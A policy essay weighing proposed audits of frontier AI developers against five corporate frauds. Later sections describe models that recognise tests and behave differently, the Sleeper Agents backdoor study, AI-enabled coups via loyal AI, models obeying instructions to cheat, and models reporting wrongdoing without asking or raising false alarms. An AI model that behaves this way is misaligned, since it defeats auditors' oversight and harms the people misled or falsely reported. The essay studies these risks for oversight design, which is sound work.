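Several groups have proposed stronger checks on AI developers than today's laws and pledges provide. Most of the proposals borrow from older industries, so we can roughly test them by asking whether the same arrangements would have stopped Enron, Wirecard, Volkswagen, Theranos or Boeing. Any answer is a guess, but the inquiries recorded enough about who knew what to make some guesses much better than others.

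### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed design so far. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI developers. According to The Decoder, AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Some of his co-authors work for METR and other organizations that would probably carry out such audits.

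They want private auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal deployment of AI, and would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in each report:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | Already |
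| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of a model's workings, computing records, interviews across the company | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related messages; authority to examine anything | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
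| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separately chosen audit teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Perhaps late 2027 |

Auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Even so, AAL-2 might have helped at Boeing, where much of the trouble came from withheld information rather than forged records. An AAL-2 auditor could have read Boeing's own record of its test pilot's slow reaction. AAL-2 auditors also repeat some of the company's tests, but repeating Volkswagen's would have produced another clean result.

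Under the design, an audit conclusion would also lapse whenever the system changed materially, until the auditor had reviewed the change. At Boeing, the 2016 redesign of MCAS would have cancelled any earlier finding that it was safe. But the rule only works if someone tells the auditor about the change, and Boeing did not tell the FAA's certification engineers. The higher levels therefore add automatic monitoring.

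Deeper access would not have fixed the audits at Enron. Arthur Andersen had helped design the Raptors, knew how they worked, and signed the accounts anyway. Brundage and colleagues address this by adding conditions on independence. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, and an oversight body must receive the unredacted report.

### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

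In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The dates in the table assume heavy investment starting soon.

Their main difficulty is that an auditor can check everything the company shows and still not know what is missing. Some dangerous actions are also very small, such as an employee switching off a safeguard or carrying a model out of a data center on a USB stick. Proposed solutions include rewarding employees who reveal hidden systems and tracking a developer's computing power to see whether its declared work explains all of it (compute accounting).

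Secrecy makes it harder to verify that a developer is honest, because the records that would show it also contain the developer's most valuable methods. Arms control inspectors have long had the same problem. Zero-knowledge proofs might solve this problem. They are a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they are still too inefficient to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects the auditor's tests from the developer and the developer's model from the auditor, but so far only on small models outside commercial use.

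The third difficulty is that a developer can change a system minutes after an audit. Auditors could work inside the company permanently, or receive an agreed signal from its data centers through a one-way link that cannot carry commands back in.

Money is a smaller obstacle, since several million dollars a year is well below the $25 million Enron paid Andersen for audit work in 2000.

In an appendix on other industries, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial audits have a weak record against deliberate fraud. They conclude that an audit scheme must either openly exclude some kinds of deception or give auditors unusually deep access. They take the idea of layered testing from food safety, where farms, dairies and regulators each test milk separately. They also conclude from the Boeing case that governments struggle to pay for expertise, which favors private auditors under public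 supervision. That is only partly right, because although the FAA was short of engineers, its managers also overruled engineers who understood the problems.

### Auditors assigned and paid through a pool

Another appendix lists alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. Insurers could pay the auditors, regulators could run a fund, business customers in high-risk sectors could contribute, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these because there is so little evidence, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The best evidence is still the Gujarat experiment.

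These payers would want different things from an audit. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want the truth, but only about harms it covers. It also can't lose more than its capital, however bad a disaster is. Business customers care about the products they buy and have little reason to pay for an audit of a model the developer uses only internally.

A levy avoids both problems, and developers could afford it. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53, and a smaller share for larger developers.

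A pool might well have stopped the fraud at Enron. Andersen's partners had put the company in their highest risk category, and a partner whose income did not depend on Enron would have found it easier to refuse to sign off on its accounts. A pool would have helped less at Wirecard, where the auditor was deceived, and would not have helped with Volkswagen's software. At Boeing, the equivalent would have been for the FAA to control the pay and promotion of the authorized representatives, but the 2020 act did not give it that control.

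Random assignment is also harder when there are few companies and few auditors. Some accounting rules treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm whose only clients were six developers of equal size would get about 17% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits. With few auditors, a developer could also guess who might be assigned to it next and offer them other work.

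### A public body that inspects the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit so that it could pay higher salaries than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. It could back-check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint its board members so that no single government controlled it.

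Such a body would have had a good chance of catching Andersen. Deloitte's review of Andersen skipped the Enron audit, but a public inspector choosing files by risk would probably have started with it.

Wirecard is less encouraging, because Germany already had an Audit Oversight Body, but it could not share its findings on EY with the regulators who were examining Wirecard. A body overseeing AI auditors would need to be free to warn other regulators, and it would need to repeat some of the auditors' tests itself instead of only rereading their files.

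California has started on a weaker version. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the final law gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of independent verification organizations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created a commission to write standards for AI auditors and procedures for suspending them. Under the original bill, if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. That presumption would have made a lenient certificate very valuable to developers, but legislators dropped it.

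### Internal audit that reports to the board

An internal audit function is a team that examines a company's own controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer might set one up. The team would check the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and how managers make safety decisions. Findings about models go out of date fastest, so the team would need to repeat those checks most often. After an incident, it could complete a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

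A developer could staff the audit team with employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company and can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. Gomez and colleagues consider a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists the most flexible option. The executive could keep the most sensitive evidence and give the specialists only what they need.

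Internal auditors have caught large frauds. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper's team at WorldCom uncovered about $3.8 billion in false accounting and reported it to the audit committee, even though the finance chief had asked her to delay the work.

An internal auditor would probably have helped most at Boeing and Volkswagen, where engineers raised objections with colleagues or bosses who wanted the project to go ahead. The auditor would have given them someone else to tell. This design would have been much weaker at Enron, whose directors had already received warnings and not acted on them, and at Theranos, where Holmes could replace the directors. Internal auditors at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX would have the same problem as at Theranos.

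### A board that sets audit standards

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) think internal audit alone easily turns into "safety-washing". They propose a permanent board, with members from developers, audit firms, governments and the public, to keep revising the rules for audits. They argue that fixed standards go out of date too quickly, and give the example of ChatGPT, which went through several models and gained new abilities within a year.

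Fixed numbers also encourage companies to go up to the limit. Enron designed the Raptors around the rule that outsiders had to put in 3%. A principle, such as requiring that the risk really pass to someone else, would have been harder to get around. But a principle only works if the auditor will apply it, and Andersen removed the partner who kept objecting.

Manheim and colleagues' most useful suggestion is that auditors should report a company's false statement even if the company has since corrected it. A company that has lied to its auditor once may have lied elsewhere too. Theranos told inspectors in 2013 that it had fixed the problems they found, and Volkswagen offered regulators a recall. A public record of such corrections would help the next inspector see a pattern.

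They would also make auditors' confidentiality agreements public, so readers know what an auditor is not allowed to say. They leave open who would fund the board and whether it could accredit auditors. Without powers over auditors or companies, a standards board could not have stopped any of the five schemes by itself.

### Resident inspectors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Krywko interviewed two critics of the idea for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

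Government inspectors would face the same temptation, but the company could not dismiss them or end their access. The US already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay at one plant so that they do not grow too close to its staff.

Theranos is the clearest case for resident inspectors. CMS's inspectors visited in 2013 without seeing the Edisons, but Theranos would have struggled to keep an inspector based in the laboratory away from them for months. Volkswagen's engineers argued about the software for years, and an inspector working among them might have heard about it.

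Regulators' staff can still miss a problem on site or fail to report what they learn. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid, although resident inspectors had been there while the damage developed. At Boeing, FAA test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign but did not tell the offices that needed to know.

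### Confirmation from cloud and chip suppliers

At Wirecard, an auditor would have learned more from one truthful reply from a bank's head office than from years of access to the company's files. Auditors of AI developers may be able to get similar outside confirmation. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, and the companies that sell the chips or rent out the data centers have their own records. An auditor could ask these companies directly and compare their answers with what the developer has declared.

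Suppose a cloud company confirms that a developer rented 50,000 chips around the clock for 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours. The developer's records explain 100 million of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 8 million chip-hours amount to

8,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 operations

Only about 7% of the computing time is missing, but that would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The auditor would therefore need quite precise records and would have to ask every supplier, since a developer could leave one off its list.

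Suppliers can more easily report how much computing a developer used than what it was used for. A developer could log a secret training run as ordinary customer use. Chips that produced a signed record of the programs they ran would make this harder, and Brundage and colleagues include such hardware checks in AAL-4.

An AI developer's suppliers may not be independent of it either. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google runs its own data centers and designs chips. Wirecard's trustee also appeared to be independent of the company. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for negligence in supplying engine controls to Volkswagen and other carmakers. An auditor should therefore compare several sources, such as chip sales, data center records and electricity use.

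Supplier records would not reveal a disabled safeguard or a stolen model, because neither needs much computing power.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models sometimes behave differently when they appear to recognise that someone is testing them. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, reported that frontier models changed their behaviour when the tasks stayed the same and only the user's apparent identity changed. When the user seemed to work for an AI developer, the models tended to be more cautious and to reason at greater length. The effects were small on average. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, while newer models' reasoning no longer does.

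Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that made its cars behave differently in emissions tests, knew what it did and discussed it in emails, so investigators had documents to find and an employee could confess. An AI model can also behave differently in tests, but it can learn to do so without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing about it. An honest developer would then give an honest auditor the same wrong result that had misled its own staff. Rewards for whistleblowers and prison for executives would not help, because there would be no guilty person to report or deter.

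A dishonest developer could still cheat by training a model on the test questions or giving the auditor a safer model than the one customers use. Auditors can guard against this by keeping their questions secret and checking that they are testing the model customers use. Neither precaution stops a model from detecting that it is being tested, even when the questions are new.

Road measurements exposed Volkswagen, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to examine what a model does in real use. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt doubts that random samples would help anticipate new problems. Rare behavior is also easy to miss. A diesel car pollutes on every trip, but if a model does something dangerous in one of every million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Auditors can also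 study a model's internal workings or vary the cues that might reveal a test, but Steinhardt said the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

### What to do about a bad finding

Even a perfect audit changes little if nobody has to act on it, as the FAA's delay in grounding the MAX showed. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, similarly says that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

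The current proposals differ most on this point. Fathom, a group that favors independent verification, compares three of them in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. GAAIA, a federal bill, would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model if outside assessors find the risk unacceptable. OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. Under OpenAI's version, an official who learned of a serious danger could be as powerless as the FAA engineers whose managers overruled them.

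The table matches the main failures in the five cases with the remedies that fit them best:

| Failure | Remedy for AI developers | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen depended on Enron's fees | A central fund that assigns and pays auditors | Few developers and few auditors |
| Enron's directors ignored warnings | Auditors who also report to a public body | The public body may not act |
| EY accepted a trustee's word for Wirecard's cash | Records directly from cloud and chip suppliers | Suppliers may have a stake in the developer |
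| German regulators waited for each other | One body with the power and duty to investigate | It may trust the company too much |
| Volkswagen's cars recognised the test | Unannounced tests and checks of real use | Models may recognise new tests, and rare behavior is easy to miss |
| Theranos kept inspectors away from its devices | Resident inspectors with the right to go anywhere | Inspectors may grow close to the staff |
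| Boeing did not tell certification engineers about a redesign | Approvals that lapse after a material change | Someone must detect the change |
| FAA managers overruled their engineers | Published reasons when managers reject a finding | Confidential evidence may keep the reasons secret |

### Standards, staff and secrets

Critics say it is too early to require AI audits because there is no agreement on what a good audit is. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on audits of whole AI systems, found that more than two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that even well-designed evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to measure.

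The lack of agreement on how safe is safe enough is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to delay audits. Without that agreement, an auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it described, followed its own policy and reported its incidents. False statements about facts of this kind were central to all five cases.

The shortage of auditors is more serious. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. The field's small size has also made auditors a political target. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety.

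There are only about half a dozen leading US developers, though. If a thorough audit took 30 people, auditing six developers would take 180, a large share of the present workforce but not an impossible number. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, which would also bring in people from outside the usual circles. If every smaller developer needed an audit too, auditors would be under pressure to do the work badly.

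Developers also worry that auditors will leak secrets or carry ideas from one developer to another. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the developer's premises and computers, and by dividing sensitive material among several people. Banks and companies planning mergers already use such methods. But these methods leave the public with less to check, and Buck points out in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that readers then have to trust a conclusion without seeing the facts behind it.

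A developer can also use security as an excuse to deny auditors access. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should assume the worst if a company withholds it without a good reason. But doing so can undermine an auditor's credibility, according to Buck, who works at Redwood Research. When the rating project AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, some staff at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible. An auditor can avoid this by reporting the refusal and declining to give an opinion, as financial auditors do.

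### False comfort and government power

A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking. Enron's directors cited Andersen's approval, and investors took comfort from EY's clean opinions on Wirecard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York City's law on bias audits of AI gives auditors reason to meet only its minimum rules on independence, and calls the likely result "audit-washing". Winecoff (2024), in *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, warned that AI companies could hire firms that do not look critically.

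Stating the assurance level in an audit report would help if readers notice it. "AAL-1" means that the company could have deceived the auditor. But many people will hear only that the developer passed, just as many investors believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. Lawmakers can limit the harm by not giving developers legal protection in return for a shallow audit.

Governments could also abuse their access. Officials might pass a developer's secrets to a favored rival, take a model for surveillance, or press the developer to change what its models say about politics. Germany's treatment of the *Financial Times* journalists shows that a regulator can use its powers against the wrong people without any corrupt motive.

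Private auditors under public supervision would reduce this risk, since officials would see the auditors' findings but not the models. If the government sends its own inspectors, the law could keep them separate from the police and the military, require a record of everything they examine and let the developer appeal to a court. These limits work only if the government obeys its own courts. Lawmakers also have to weigh the risk against that of leaving the same powerful systems under the control of a few executives whom nobody can inspect.

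### Whether accounting is the right comparison

There are good reasons to doubt the claim by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. An accountant mostly compares past transactions with agreed rules and expresses the result in money, while an AI auditor has to judge what a model might do in situations that have not yet arisen. A company can also correct false accounts and compensate its shareholders, but it cannot recall a dangerous model after someone has copied it.

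Buck also separates two jobs that people often call auditing. One is producing new facts, for example by attacking a developer's security. The other is judging whether all the evidence supports the developer's claims. They need different skills, and he sees little reason for one organization to do both.

The comparison is much stronger for incentives. Buck shared a reader's concern that assessors may fear losing access as Andersen feared losing Enron's business, though he said Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers. The problem is also not limited to accounting, since Volkswagen, Theranos and Boeing misled their overseers mainly about products rather than accounts.

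AI auditors can run the same model through thousands of different situations and compare the results, which is one advantage they have over accountants, who cannot rerun a company's year.

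## Detection when AI does most of a company's work

Most of these oversight designs depend on auditors being able to interview employees and on some employees speaking up. Employees revealed more of the large US frauds around 2000 than any other group did. A developer that hands most of its work to AI systems will have fewer people whom auditors could interview or who could speak up.

### Who kept quiet in the five cases

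None of the inquiries counted everyone who took part in the deceptions or knew enough to object. Their findings give a rough picture:

| Company | Who took part or kept quiet | What insiders did | What exposed the problem first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Senior executives, deal staff who reported to Fastow, Andersen partners | Watkins warned Lay privately | The press |
| Wirecard | According to prosecutors, a few managers, with outside helpers | Gill's documents reached reporters | Short sellers and the press |
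| Volkswagen | Engineers and several levels of supervisors | One employee told CARB in August 2015 | Road tests by university researchers |
| Theranos | Holmes, Balwani and laboratory staff | Rosendorff talked to a reporter, Cheung complained to CMS | Insiders, through the press and CMS |
| Boeing | Two technical pilots, and others who each knew a part | Some objected internally; a whistleblower helped Congress later | Two crashes |

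Theranos is the only one of these cases in which insiders were the first to expose the wrongdoing. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the software in 2006, but apparently none of them told a regulator for nine years, and a university team with about $69,000 exposed the problem first. Wrongdoing that many employees know about is therefore less likely to be reported than one might expect.

But insiders often confirmed what outsiders suspected. CARB had been questioning Volkswagen for more than a year when the employee spoke, and the company formally admitted the defeat device about two weeks later. Cheung told inspectors in her complaint which machines to look at.

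### Refusing and telling

Employees informally limit what their leaders can do by refusing to take part or by telling someone outside the company.

A single refusal usually only delays the leader. When Rosendorff resigned, Theranos replaced him with a dermatologist who rarely came in. Refusal is much stronger when many people join in and the leader cannot replace them, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. But they used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed, so collective refusal does not always help overseers.

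Any one person who knows about a fraud can report it to an outsider. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it within five years is 98% if 40 people know and 33% if four people know.

Real employees don't decide independently whether to speak up, because they have the same boss and notice when their colleagues say nothing. The long silence at Volkswagen suggests that 40 real employees may count as far fewer than 40 independent ones in this calculation. Still, a leader who needs fewer helpers runs a smaller risk of being exposed.

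### How much of Anthropic's work AI does

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), which cites Anthropic's stock market filing. In the third quarter, the average engineer produced over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic pointed out that this measures the amount of code, not productivity.

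It also does not measure how many people understand the code. Even if an engineer can review ten times as much code as she used to write, she would still read less than a quarter of what she now produces with Claude.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The 26% is an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

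People still choose research goals better than Claude does, according to the filing, and someone supervises each project, so these figures don't mean that nobody understands a quarter of the research. But a supervisor can know a project's goal and result without having followed the steps in between, which is where Volkswagen's defeat device was.

The important measure for concealment is how few people could run a project without anyone else knowing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of work that AI leads, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power, but not this. Leaders can also lose track of their company's progress when nobody is hiding anything. According to TecStudio, Anthropic admitted in a filing that it had noticed some significant accelerations in its own progress only after they happened.

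### The argument that AI removes both checks

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out the main worry. It is about seizing state power, but much of its reasoning also applies to companies. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that can do those people's jobs remove the need for their cooperation. A leader could make the systems loyal to himself, either openly or in a way others would not detect. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves.

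Researchers have shown that something like a hidden loyalty is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

Obedient AI could have helped the leaders in at least two of the five cases. At Volkswagen, one supervisor could have asked AI for the software without involving the engineers who objected. At Enron, Fastow could have had AI agents negotiate both sides of a deal and fill in the approval form.

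Wirecard fits the argument less well, because although AI could easily have produced 200 million convincing payment records, the scheme also needed a trustee in Singapore and people inside two Philippine banks. Theranos would still have needed staff at Walgreens to draw blood, and they could see how often they drew it from a vein rather than a finger. At Boeing, by contrast, no one who dealt with the FAA had all the facts about MCAS. An AI system with access to every file might have connected the redesign with the test pilot's slow reaction, if someone had asked it to look for such connections.

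AI therefore removes the most risk of detection for a leader whose scheme happens entirely on the company's own computers, where much of an AI developer's work takes place.

### Fuller records

Automated work can also leave better evidence. An executive's spoken order to an engineer to destroy a document may leave no trace, but an instruction to an AI agent has to pass through a computer, which can store it. Investigators could later give the same instruction to the same model and watch what it does.

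Anthropic already checks its agents' work on a large scale. According to Soni, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform in August, and software screened every action before an agent carried it out. The software blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month.

That comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 11 people working full-time, and most of the actions would presumably be ordinary mistakes. The screening is also Anthropic's own, so it does more to protect the company from its agents than to protect outsiders from the company.

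Even honest experts can struggle to interpret full records. In its November review, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine that evidence.

The agents might report a fraud or refuse to take part in it. But unlike 30,000 employees, 30,000 agents running on one model share the same training. If that training taught the model to stay silent, probably all of them will. If it taught the model to report fraud, a leader would find it very hard to hide a large scheme from all of them without changing the model.

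### Logs that a company cannot secretly rewrite

A tamper-evident log makes it obvious if someone changes an old entry. For each entry, a program computes a short code, called a hash, from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it. Changing one word in an old entry changes its hash and every later one. The company can send its newest hash to an outsider every hour without revealing what is in the entries. If it then rewrites last month's records, the new hashes won't match the ones the outsider already has.

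Such a log would have exposed the false date on Enron's hedge of its Avici shares, because it would have contained no agreement from that day. It would also have shown that documents were missing at Volkswagen, though a hash cannot restore a deleted file. Recovering the file requires an outsider to hold a full copy, which is a much bigger security risk for an AI developer.

The company's own engineers could switch the log off, but the outsider would notice within an hour that the hashes had stopped. Running the agents on chips that are not connected to the log is a more promising way to cheat, so auditors would also need to account for the developer's computing power. Nor could auditors tell from the log whether an entry was true when someone made it; Wirecard, for example, could have kept a flawless log of the payments it invented.

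Website security provides good evidence that these logs can catch a company understating a problem. By 2015, companies that issue security certificates for websites were recording many of them in public logs built on a similar principle. Google noticed that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own sites without permission. Symantec reviewed its records and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs after a few minutes' work (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2015), and Symantec's next review found over 2,600. An AI developer's logs would be mostly secret, so far fewer people could search them.

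### Auditors with standing access

Auditors permanently based in a company's offices could partly replace employees as a source of information. METR staff already work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations. These evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor the company's published measures.

One such measure is the split in computing power between safety and capabilities, which METR had to stop examining. According to Soni, Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capability work, so the true share may be higher, and an evaluator with standing access could check.

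Anthropic could end evaluators' access, because no law requires it. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company will take in evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Having several organizations inside makes it harder to dismiss one quietly. The main evidence that such access works is METR's reviews, which covered a company that had invited the reviewers. METR also uses free model access from AI companies for research and engineering, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

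Brundage and colleagues list staff interviews among the things auditors need, but interviews become less useful as automation leaves fewer employees who know how the work was done. Auditors would have to rely more on logs and code. They would also have to test whether the logs record what matters, a job that Gomez and colleagues give to internal auditors.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share. This is practical, but a developer that supplies the summarizing model can influence what the summary leaves out. Auditors should at least choose the model and test it on files whose contents they already know.

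### AI systems that refuse or report

Davidson said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that companies should hand work to AI systems that follow the law and company rules, not just the chief executive's orders. The systems would report suspicious activity to several powerful people, so that no single person could suppress a report.

The evidence suggests that older AI models, at least, can't be relied on to refuse dishonest instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people and language models reported results on behalf of someone who could gain from a lie. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models obeyed far more often than the people did. The most effective safeguard was an explicit instruction not to cheat, which a dishonest leader would not give.

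Models sometimes report wrongdoing. In one test described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model had an email account, files from an invented drug company that was falsifying trial data, and instructions to act boldly on its values. It reported the fraud to the US drug regulator without asking anyone. Anthropic warned that such actions could misfire if a model has incomplete or misleading information.

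AI models sometimes raise false alarms. When Anthropic tested 14 models with its auditing tool Petri in 2025, some tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the sea. The researchers suspected that the models were reacting to how much the story resembled a scandal rather than to actual harm. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police shows that an unwanted report can also reach a real authority.

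Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many false reports. If 30,000 agents each complete ten tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 leads to a false report, there will be three false reports a day, or about 1,100 a year. If a real fraud produced five reports in the same year, someone would have to find them among the false ones. A regulator with a few trained staff could manage this, but a police tip line probably could not. Reports should therefore go to a designated office that expects them and can ask for the underlying records.

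Leaders could switch off this safeguard more easily than any of the others. They could retrain the model, or use a version without its usual refusals, which developers keep for testing. They may not need to change the model at all. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that models reported misconduct less often when the task was more complex, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow. A leader could also divide a scheme into pieces that each look harmless. All these experiments used invented situations, so they can't show how often a model would catch a real executive who was trying to avoid detection.

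### Shared control over key decisions

The remaining option is to prevent anyone from taking certain steps alone. Anthropic is building some of this into its ownership. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), when Anthropic goes public, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. Employees will get a separate class of shares with voting rights only on limited matters.

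Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust. If that is right, the founders would need the employees' agreement, which gives employees a formal power to refuse. But managers decide who works at the company. If Anthropic replaced most of its staff with Claude, a much smaller group of employees might cast those votes, and the people seeking their agreement would have hired them.

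Shared control can also cover technical steps, for example by requiring two people to approve a change before the software accepts it. Banks have long used such rules for vaults and large payments. The rules work well against a lone thief, but badly when the people approving answer to the same boss. Enron required three executives to approve Fastow's deals, but none of them checked whether the deals were fair.

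At least one of the approvals should therefore come from outside the company, and the outsider needs a key that the company's administrators cannot replace. Nobody has yet shown that this works at a frontier developer. It would also slow the company down, and an unavailable or uncooperative outsider could delay an urgent security fix. A developer could limit the rule to the few steps a determined leader would want to take first, such as turning off the logs, ending an auditor's access or retraining a model to stop reporting.
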